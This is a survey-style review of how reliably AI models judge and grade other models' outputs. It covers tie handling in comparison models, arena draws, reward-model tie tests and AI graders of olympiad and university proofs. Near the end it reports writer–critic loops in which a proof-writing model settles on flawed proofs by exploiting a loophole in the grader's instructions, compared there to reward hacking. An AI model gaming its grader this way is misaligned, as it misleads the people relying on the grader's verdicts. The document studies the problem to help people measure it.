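Consistency tests can establish a minimum number of errors for a judge, but not a maximum. Sage counts the changes needed to make a judge's verdicts fit a ranking. A fully correct set of verdicts would need none, so the judge must have made at least that many errors. On the hard sets, at least 14% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and 22% of GPT-5-Chat's must have been wrong, if picking a winner between equal answers counts as an error. The actual error rates could be higher, because even a judge that ranked every set exactly backwards would get a perfect score for consistency.

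Reward models that give each response a fixed score pass these tests automatically, because the scores always form a ranking, but many did poorly on JudgeBench.

Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The worked examples that reversed GPT-3.5's position bias also raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but left its agreement with people about the same. GPT-4 was also much more consistent on maths questions (86%) than on humanities questions (36%), though Zheng and colleagues note that judges' verdicts on maths were often wrong.

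Consistency can still help developers choose a judge. Across 13 judges, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between order inconsistency and error rates on questions from RewardBench 2. This may be because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. If so, the correlation could fail to hold for a judge trained specifically to be consistent.

Inconsistency may also do little harm. If two responses are equally good, a developer who has to keep one loses nothing by choosing at random. Feng and colleagues warn that inconsistent judges threaten training and methods that select among sampled responses, but the threat depends on how many of the hard pairs contain a difference worth detecting. Researchers could partly answer this by checking whether judges were inconsistent on the maths questions mainly when both answers were correct or also when only one was.

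The damage also depends on how the judge decides close calls. Suppose a judge compares two equally good models on 1,000 questions. If it guesses every time, each model's win rate will usually be within about three points of 50%. If it chooses by position, showing every pair in both orders cancels the effect. But if it picks the longer answer in a fifth of the comparisons and guesses on the rest, a model that always writes the longer answer will win about 60% of the time. Repeating the comparisons or swapping the order won't remove that advantage.

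## Ties and verdicts of equal quality

A judge that can call a tie doesn't have to invent a preference between two equally good responses, but a tie can also hide a difference that matters. Four pairs of solutions to the counting problem, where the answer is 243, could each end in a tie for a different reason:

| Pair | Reason for the tie | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, equally clear solutions | They are equally good | Keep either one |
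| The correct solution and the one that stops at 234 | The judge misses the omitted case | Use a stronger judge or a reference answer |
| Two correct solutions, one slightly clearer | The judge gives both 9 out of 10 | Compare the two directly or use finer scores |
| The solutions that end at 126 and 234 | Both are wrong | Reject both and generate new ones |

A judge can tell a pair of good responses from a pair of bad ones if it has a separate verdict for each kind of pair, as in Stephan and colleagues' maths experiment.

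### Models of ties

In the Bradley–Terry model, every comparison has a winner. Two extensions, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), allow ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for both. Let each response have a strength π = exp(x), where x is its score.

In the Rao–Kupper model, the judge calls a tie when the difference it perceives is below a threshold η. With ν = exp(η), the probabilities are

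P(i wins) = π_i / (π_i + νπ_j)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)π_iπ_j / ((π_i + νπ_j)(νπ_i + π_j)).

Davidson's model instead makes ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(i wins) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j))

P(tie) = ν√(π_iπ_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j)).

Suppose the second response has a strength of 1. With ν = 2 in the Rao–Kupper model and ν = 1 in Davidson's, both models give a tie probability of one third when the responses are equal. The probability falls as the first response gets stronger:

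| Strength of first response | Rao–Kupper: first wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Rao–Kupper: second wins | Davidson: first wins | Davidson: tie | Davidson: second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 88.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 4.8% |

Davidson's model and the Rao–Kupper model give different results when a researcher drops the ties. If the first response is four times as strong as the second, it wins four times as often as it loses in Davidson's model, as in Bradley–Terry, but six times as often in the Rao–Kupper model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces the difference to Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds between two options to equal the ratio of their strengths. Davidson built his model on that axiom, and the Rao–Kupper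 model violates it. If judges behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, dropping ties therefore exaggerates the gap between two responses.

A tie rate alone can't show whether the gap is small or the judge is insensitive. In the Rao–Kupper model, a third of verdicts are ties if the responses are equally strong and ν is 2, or if one is four times as strong as the other and ν is 2.83. The remaining verdicts distinguish these cases, because they split evenly in the first and favour the better response by about seven to one in the second. But if the judge missed the difference entirely, those verdicts would split evenly too, and the model would give the responses equal strengths.

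### What draws mean in chatbot arenas

In Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and can declare a tie. When Ameli and colleagues fitted the two tie models to these votes, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. The fit improved greatly when they let the tie threshold vary with the pair of chatbots, so the frequency of ties depends on more than the difference in the chatbots' scores.

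In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other causes of draws in three sets of arena votes, 30% to 40% of which were draws. Draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings, and were slightly rarer, by 4% to 11%, only in the most unequal tenth of pairings. But they were 37% more likely on questions rated very easy and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, where two models can easily give the same right answer.

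If many draws meant that both answers had failed, draws should also be more common on hard questions, but the researchers found no significant increase. However, users may not notice when both answers to a hard question are wrong. The difficulty and objectivity ratings also came from an AI model, GPT-4.1.

Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equal and move their ratings closer together. The researchers found that skipping rating updates after draws improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference. The gains are small. For example, the Elo system's accuracy on one dataset rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

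These results are consistent with ties becoming more likely as two responses get closer in quality, because a model's rating is an average over many questions, and two unequal models can give equally good answers to an easy one. But the results are a reason not to infer from a draw on one question that two models are equally capable.

### Scoring several right answers

Reward models can also score one answer higher than another that is equally good. Malik and colleagues test for this in the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, which has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that each have several right answers.

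The domain's score combines two conditions. Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the right answers. These invented scores show how a reward model can meet both conditions, only the first, or neither:

| Reward model | Red | Green | Indigo | Pink (wrong) | Brown (wrong) | Spread among right answers | Lowest right minus highest wrong |
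|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 9.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 8.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

Model A meets both conditions. Model B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but under the Bradley–Terry formula its scores give red a 97% chance of beating indigo and indigo only a 73% chance of beating pink. Training a generator on those scores would push it more strongly to say "red" instead of "indigo" than to say "indigo" instead of "pink". Model C ranks a wrong answer above a right one.

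A version of LMUnit built on Llama 3.1 70B has the highest Ties score, 90.6, among the models Malik and colleagues list. Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the benchmark overall, scored 81.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2.

Training data seem to matter a great deal. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 when trained on another, and 87.6 when trained on both. The combined score is close to the 88.3 of a much larger model built on Llama 3.1 70B. With so few prompts, some of these differences may be due to chance.

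It's unclear how much these scores matter in practice. They correlated less with the quality of best-of-N selection than scores in most other domains did, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of tasks that require this skill. Questions like the one about the rainbow also don't test whether a reward model can detect a subtle error.

Coarse scores can help on this test, since a judge that gives every right answer 10 and every wrong answer 1 passes it perfectly. They are less useful for choosing between responses of different quality. In the benchmark's other domains, Malik and colleagues found that AI judges rating responses from 1 to 10 often gave several the same rating.

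### When unequal responses get equal scores

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much harm such ties do. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, all from Llama models of 70 or 405 billion parameters. It used only about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave identical scores to 67% of response pairs. The reference scores, which Landesberg took from an existing dataset, were identical for only 16% of pairs.

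Landesberg measures a judge's usefulness by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random selection that it achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks).

Suppose four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74. If the judge gives all four the same score, it has to pick at random and its recovery is zero. If it ties only the top two, its pick averages 0.80, for a recovery of 37%.

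GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had received good responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to one prompt.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 directly compare the responses in 7,000 pairs, with ties allowed. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%.

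Few of the original ties seem to have been between equal responses. GPT-5 had given identical scores to both responses in roughly 4,190 pairs, but the reference scores differed on 3,662 of them. When GPT-5 compared the responses in those 3,662 pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy rose with the gap in the reference scores, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones.

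Landesberg concludes that many ties came from coarse scoring and not from an inability to tell the responses apart. That is plausible, but seeing both responses at once may also have helped GPT-5 detect differences, as it helped the judges in Son and colleagues' test with planted errors. Landesberg also rounded GPT-5's scores to 20 levels and found no change in recovery, but this is little evidence about the effect of coarseness because GPT-5 was already using only about 20 levels.

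The improvement may not carry over to other settings. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad response, and these inflate recovery. When Landesberg compared all pairs among four responses in a test that also counted the cost, direct comparison did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Scoring each response separately also worked much better with a newer judge, GPT-5.2, which achieved a recovery of 69.4% on 500 of the prompts.

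### Contradictory verdicts on search results

Some studies count a tie when a judge gives contradictory verdicts, even though it never declared a tie. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models choose which of two passages better answered a search query. Human assessors had graded one passage higher in every pair. Each model judged the pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. If it picked a different passage the second time, the researchers counted a tie.

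The reported tie rates range from 24% to 45%. The 24% figure is probably a misprint, because that judge's right, wrong and tied verdicts add up to only 94%. A tie rate of 30% would bring the total to 100%. When the judges made the same choice with the responses in both orders, they were right 85% to 93% of the time.

Yu and colleagues interpret a contradiction as the judge treating the passages as equally relevant, but it could also mean that the judge chose by position. In about 75% of the contradictory cases, the judge assigned a probability above 95% to its choice in both orders, which doesn't look like indecision.

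Search passages are a limited stand-in for responses from strong models. A passage that doesn't answer the query should be easier to reject than a wrong solution that shares most of its text with a correct one. Yet the judges contradicted themselves on nearly a third of pairs of a top-graded and a non-relevant passage, so small judges can miss differences that are clear to people. Because these judges had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, their tie rates are weak evidence of how today's strongest judges would handle two strong responses.

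### Breaking ties with the judge's probabilities

A judge's written score leaves out information that can break a tie. Before writing a score, a language model calculates a probability for each possible one, and developers usually keep only the most likely. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities to two responses:

| Response | Score of 7 | Score of 8 | Score of 9 | Most likely score | Average score |
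|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 8 | 8.2 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 8 | 7.8 |

When a judge's most likely scores for two responses tie, its probability-weighted average scores can still favour one of them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two scoring methods on RewardBench, using a scale from 1 to 9. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. On those pairs, comparing averages identified the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

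If a tie counts as half right, those figures predict gains in overall accuracy of 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama. The actual gains were 4.0 points for GPT-4o, from 84.0% to 88.0%, and 7.1 for Llama, from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from breaking ties.

When the researchers extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. GPT-5 used only about 20 values in Landesberg's study, which also suggests that a judge given more scores may not use them.

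Probabilities can also help when a judge's choice changes with the order of the responses. Suppose it favours A with 90% probability in one order and B with 60% in the other. Counting its choices gives a tie, but A's average probability is 65%. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, averaging the probabilities before choosing raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. Averaging may help less when the judge is almost certain in both orders, as it often was in Yu and colleagues' study.

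Asking the judge to explain itself before scoring concentrates its probability on fewer scores. With explanations, the averaging method's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama, but only from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues asked for only brief explanations, and longer reasoning clearly helped o3-mini on JudgeBench, so their result is not a good reason to avoid reasoning when the task is to find a subtle error.

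Comparing averages also produces a winner when two responses are equally good, because the probabilities will rarely match exactly. RewardBench couldn't reveal this drawback, since every pair in it has a preferred response.

In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the judge's preference on a scale with two cutoffs and predict a tie when it falls between them. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), the Rao–Kupper model is the version with symmetric cutoffs. Maia Polo and colleagues fit the cutoffs to a small set of human verdicts, which can correct a judge that calls ties more or less readily than people do. If people miss an error, though, the corrected judge will miss it too.

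### Dropping ties, halving them or counting them wrong

If a judge is right on a share r of pairs, wrong on w and tied on t, researchers can report its accuracy as r/(r + w), r + t/2 or r. These formulas drop ties, count them as half right and count them as wrong. The choice can reverse a ranking, as Yu and colleagues' results on the 2019 set of search queries show:

| Judge | Ties dropped | Ties counted as half right | Ties counted as wrong |
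|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 92.7% | 73.3% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 89.5% | 72.2% | 50.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.8% | 74.3% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.7% | 73.6% | 57.6% |

Qwen is the best judge and Llama the worst if ties don't count, but Llama is the best if ties count as wrong. If ties count as half right, all four judges score within about two points of each other.

The rule for scoring ties also changes how much direct comparison appears to help in Landesberg's study. Direct comparison raises GPT-5's accuracy from 75.2% to 81.1% if ties are dropped, and from 60.5% to 80.6% if they count as half right. These figures imply that it would raise accuracy from about 31% to about 80% if ties counted as wrong.

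Counting a tie as half right makes sense when a developer will break it at random, because a random choice between two responses is right half the time. Malik and colleagues apply the same principle to four responses, giving a judge a half, a third or a quarter of a point when the correct response ties for the top rating with one, two or three others. Counting ties as wrong suits hard pairs better.

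Dropping ties makes sense if a person will decide the tied cases, but the tie rate then has to appear beside the accuracy. Otherwise a judge could score close to 100% by calling a tie on all but the easiest pairs. None of the three rules works when the responses are equally good, since a tie should then earn full credit.

In ranking models, Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each model. If every pair of models is compared equally often, this gives the same ranking as Davidson's model, which *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes as equivalent to giving two points for a win and one for a tie. But it makes the gap between models look smaller. A model that wins 30% of its comparisons, loses 10% and ties the rest has a win rate of 60% if ties count as half wins and 75% if they are left out.

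## AI graders and mathematicians on flawed proofs

Proofs are harder for AI judges to grade than solutions with a final answer. A judge can reject the solution to the counting problem that ends with 234 by working out the correct answer, 243. But many olympiad problems ask for a proof of a stated fact, so there is no final answer to check. Even when there is one, a proof can reach it through an invalid argument. One false step can also invalidate pages of later work, so a grader has to find the error and then decide how much of the proof still holds.

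### Marks out of seven

Olympiads usually mark a proof from 0 to 7. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes four bands: 0 for an incorrect proof, 1–3 for partial progress, 4–6 for a nearly complete proof and 7 for a fully correct one. A marking scheme lists the steps that earn points and the mistakes that limit the mark.

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns a polynomial of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Every real factor of a certain lower degree k has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that some root of the polynomial is not a real number. The reference proof assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction:

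| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Show that it is enough to consider n = k + 1 | 1 |
| Remove one root at a time to get n factors, each with a zero coefficient. Only n − 2 positions can hold the zero, so two factors have it in the same position | 2 |
| Show that the part these two factors share has two neighbouring zero coefficients | 2 |
| Show that a polynomial with distinct real roots can't have two neighbouring zero coefficients | 2 |

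A proof that stops after the second step gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed fourth step gets at most 5. A grader that misses the flaw will give it 7.

Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs by OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, one from each model for each of 145 problems from six competitions. Five experts marked the proofs. All five had experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. The experts used the schemes as a guide and gave credit for valid alternative proofs.

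Forty-one percent of the proofs were marked by more than one expert, and their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. They settled larger differences by discussion. The experts could consult an AI-generated judgment while marking, which may have drawn their marks closer to those of AI graders.

### What graders gain from a marking scheme

Ma and colleagues then had eight models mark the same proofs, with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. In the table, the error is the average distance from the experts' mark, and the bias is positive if the grader was too generous.

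| Grader | Error without scheme | Error with scheme and reference | Bias without scheme | Bias with scheme and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 0.96 | +0.92 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.06 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.37 | +1.57 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.34 | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.63 | 1.53 | +2.36 | +0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 1.36 | +2.58 | +0.73 |
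| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.20 | +2.61 | +1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.95 | 3.21 | +3.90 | +3.16 |

The experts' average mark was about 2.4, so giving every proof 0 would have produced an average error of about 2.4. Without the scheme and reference, the last four graders in the table had larger average errors than that.

The best grader, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, gives o3 the marking scheme and a reference solution and takes the median of five marks. Its average error was 0.93 points, and it was within a point of the experts on 77.7% of proofs. The experts agreed with each other about ten percentage points more often, but that figure covers only the proofs that more than one of them marked.

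ProofGrader gave at least two points too many to 10.8% of proofs and at least two too few to 12.2%. This near-balance is good evidence that AI graders don't have to be lenient, especially because the average mark was 2.4, which left more room to mark too high than too low. But the balance depends on the extra material, since o3 alone marked almost a full point too high.

Using the same marking schemes as the experts also made the AI graders more accurate. When Ma and colleagues replaced these schemes with newly generated ones, the average error of a single o3 run rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. ProofGrader would therefore probably be somewhat less accurate on new problems, for which a developer would have to generate a scheme that no expert had used.

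Without the extra material, o3 described its own proof for a 2022 Putnam problem as "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With the material, o3 identified a key inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof 1. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the grader disagreed most, by at least four points. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error.

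They also found that o3 without the extra material was 1.7 points too generous on average to proofs worth 0 to 2, but gave proofs worth 5 to 7 lower marks than the better-informed version did. They interpret this as difficulty in judging how much progress a proof makes. Any unreliable grader would show some of the same pattern, because a mark can't be too low for a proof worth 0 or too high for one worth 7.

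### Fatal gaps that look like omissions

Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs that ProofGrader had misgraded by two points or more in at least two of its five runs, and found three ways it gave too much credit.

Some proofs had all the parts that the marking scheme led the grader to expect, in the right order, but their central claim was false. In one, o3 rewrote a key condition incorrectly and concluded that a range of values always satisfied it.

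In other cases, the grader treated a fatal gap as a missing justification. DeepSeek-R1 based one proof on the claim that a certain function is never negative. Checking a few values shows that the claim is false, so every step that depends on it fails. If the claim had been true but unproved, a small deduction of points would have been right. To tell the two cases apart, a grader has to test the claim instead of just noting that the proof doesn't justify it.

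The third kind was trust in an elaborate method. Gemini assigned "heights" to points and used them to build an ordering. The argument required that the ordering be consistent and that certain paths not cross, but Gemini never checked either condition.

ProofGrader also scored some proofs too low for reasons unrelated to hidden errors. R1 began one proof with a false claim, then started again and found a valid argument. Human markers judge the final argument, but ProofGrader penalised the abandoned attempt as well. In another proof, ProofGrader rejected a long chain of later steps because of one mislabelled point. It sometimes deducted marks twice for the same mistake.

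### Proofs by strong and weak generators

ProofGrader made errors on 28.9% of o3's proofs, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% of the proofs from the other two generators. Ma and colleagues suspect a bias, because ProofGrader is built on o3. Any such bias didn't favour o3's proofs, since a single run of o3 marked them 0.37 points too low on average. o3 was also the strongest of the three generators, and its proofs may have been harder to mark.

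Every grader marked its own proofs higher than expected, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points, after adjusting for its overall leniency and for how leniently the three graders together marked each generator's proofs. Before that adjustment, Gemini seems a clearer case of favouritism because it gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many, but o3 and R1 were also more lenient with Gemini's proofs than with most other generators' proofs.

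Experts also graded proofs by two much weaker models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 36 of the problems. About 70% of these proofs scored 0, and ProofGrader's average error fell to 0.43. Ma and colleagues conclude that weaker models' proofs are generally easier to grade.

Their other results support this only for capable graders with a marking scheme. Without the scheme and reference, average errors were higher than on the strong generators' proofs, at 1.76 for o3, 3.65 for R1 and 3.93 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o must have been giving several marks to proofs that mostly deserved none. A lenient grader can overmark a worthless proof by more than any other, so the average error is a poor measure of how well hidden the mistakes are. The share of flawed proofs that a grader passes is a better one.

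### University-level proofs

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, measured that share. They had five models write proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, in ten fields from analysis to graph theory. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

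Seven AI judges then scored the same proofs, and the table shows three of the judges. The last column and the rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 18% |
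| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 27% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because the flawed proofs it accepted and the valid proofs it rejected partly cancel out. A developer who compared only pass rates would miss that DeepSeek-V3 accepted 40% of the flawed proofs.

Some of these false acceptances involve only small differences in score. If the experts gave a proof 0.75 and the judge gave it 0.9, the judge was off by 0.15 but still accepted a flawed proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by 0.13 on average. But Gonzalez and colleagues describe proofs in the 0.75 band as well structured and plausible, with a few subtle but fatal gaps, which are the errors a reader would want the judge to catch.

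In an algorithms problem, one generated proof assumed that a graph was finite to make its argument terminate, although the problem allowed infinite graphs. In a graph theory problem, another proof assumed the correspondence it was supposed to prove. The experts routinely deducted 0.5 to 0.75 for assumptions like these, while AI judges often gave credit for a persuasive structure.

The judges were most lenient in combinatorics, where Llama's scores were on average 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted standard steps without a full derivation, while these judges required one.

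The difference between fields may come partly from the proofs themselves. Two of the five generators produced passable proofs for only 9% and 27% of the combinatorics problems, so the judges had far more chances to over-credit a flawed proof than in a field where nearly every proof was sound.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without a derivation. Its correlation with the experts barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and the researchers conclude that better instructions do little to improve a judge. But the experts had marked with the original rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one wouldn't be expected to agree with them more. The judge also had a rubric in both cases, so the result doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' finding that a marking scheme is much better than none.

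### When a marking scheme misleads the grader

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that some AI graders did worse with a marking scheme than without one. They made 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs by planting errors in the reference solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems. Two experts marked each proof, and their marks were within a point of each other 85% of the time.

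The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A difference of four points therefore counts 16 times as much as a difference of one. The two experts' kappa was 0.76. The table gives averages over repeated single gradings by some of the models.

| Grader | Kappa with scheme and reference | Kappa without | Error with scheme and reference | Error without |
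|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 2.15 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.51 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.62 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 2.28 | 1.70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 2.23 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 0.23 | 0.07 | 2.36 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 3.07 | 2.44 |
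| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.10 | 2.14 |

The strongest graders improved with the scheme, but several others agreed less with the experts. Given the scheme and the reference solution, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 2.9 points too many out of seven, and GPT-4o gave 3.1 too many. Ospanov and colleagues examined the smaller models' responses and found that these models often couldn't follow the reference solution and invented things instead. Size can't fully explain the decline, because Kimi K2.5 is large and also did worse.

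Another reason may be that each flawed proof is an altered copy of the reference solution. Suppose a copy of the polynomial proof contains all four steps but gets the third one wrong. A grader that only checks whether each listed step is present will give it 7. Without the list, the same grader has to rely on its own reading of the argument and may be more cautious.

This would explain why the two olympiad studies got opposite results for GPT-4o. The extra material reduced GPT-4o's average error from 3.00 to 2.20 on the proofs that Ma and colleagues collected, which models had written without a reference solution, but increased it from 2.14 to 3.10 on the altered copies. Researchers could test this explanation by planting the same errors in correct proofs that use a different approach from the reference. If resemblance to the reference is the problem, the scheme should increase the error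 less on those proofs.

The sample has only 48 proofs of six problems, so small differences between graders mean little. Reasoning made a much larger difference. With the same marking scheme and reference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a kappa of 0.63 when it reasoned before marking and 0.23 when it didn't.

### Refining a proof until the grader accepts it

The studies described so far use proofs as the generator first wrote them. Many systems for hard mathematics instead have one copy of a model write a proof and a second copy criticise it, then revise the proof until the critic is satisfied. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe how these revisions can settle on a "cognitive well", a wrong proof that both the writer and the critic consider basically correct.

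Their main example is an earlier system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which other researchers had tested on 30 difficult olympiad-style problems. For 28 of them, the system produced a proof that its internal grader scored 7 out of 7 in five separate checks. A grader that had a reference solution judged most of those proofs completely wrong, and human experts gave the system a score of only 24%.

The high acceptance rate among the system's final proofs is partly due to the system revising and restarting until a proof passes, so these figures don't mean that the grader would accept almost any flawed proof. If a flawed proof has a 30% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has only a 0.24% chance of passing all five. But the system can restart up to 100 times, with about 20 rounds of revision each time. If it never found a correct proof and every revision was an independent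 attempt, the chance that at least one of 2,000 flawed proofs passed would still be 99%.

The problem is probably worse with real revisions than with independent attempts, because each revision responds to the grader's last objections and so removes the flaws the grader can detect and leaves those it can't. Dang and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the measure instead of the goal. They also found that the writer was exploiting a loophole in the grader's instructions, so those instructions may have caused some of the false acceptances.

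They argue that it is reasonable to ask a grader whether a proof is complete, but not how close it is to complete. A grader that can't solve the problem can't determine whether a gap needs one more line or a new idea. This fits the fatal gaps that ProofGrader misclassified as missing justifications, although ProofGrader had a reference solution.

### How well the best graders do

Strong graders with the right material can still be very useful. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464 proofs. When ProofGrader picked the best proof for each problem, the experts' marks for its choices averaged 4.14, compared with 4.62 for a perfect selector.

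When an o3 judge only called proofs correct or incorrect, the proofs it selected scored 2.48. In the main dataset, o3's proofs of the 2025 problems averaged about 2.8, so selecting this way may have been no better than choosing at random. The judge gives many of the 16 proofs the same verdict and can't rank them, which hurts selection when no proof is perfect.

In another favourable result, Dang and colleagues found that an AI grader with reference solutions and detailed marking guidelines gave marks that correlated with human marks at 0.93 on the benchmark of 30 hard problems and its easier companion set. They caution that the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs, but experts who marked two full runs of the team's own system largely agreed with the grader. A high correlation does not rule out consistently generous marking, because a grader that gave every proof exactly two points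 too many would still have a correlation of 1.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found very high agreement between AI judges and humans, but also systematic biases. One of those studies found that models approach human performance when classifying proofs as correct or incorrect, but may do worse on their own proofs.

Petrov and colleagues used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to check proofs for problems with a known final answer. They compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of GPT-5.4, resolved the differences by hand and estimated its accuracy at 93.5%. This procedure would miss any flawed proof that both models accepted. The known answers also made the task easier, as the researchers intended.

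The worst failures in these studies came mainly from weaker graders. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B gave generous marks to almost everything, even with a marking scheme, while o3, given the same material, had no bias on average. In the university study, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro didn't. For the first two, the correlation was below 0.2, so typesetting explains very little of their leniency.

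Stronger graders also accept fluent proofs with fatal gaps. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of flawed university proofs, and o3 without a reference gave full marks to the flawed Putnam proof. The best kappa that Ospanov and colleagues obtained from a 2026 model was 0.66, below the experts' 0.76. These studies don't show whether the stronger models released since then still have this problem.

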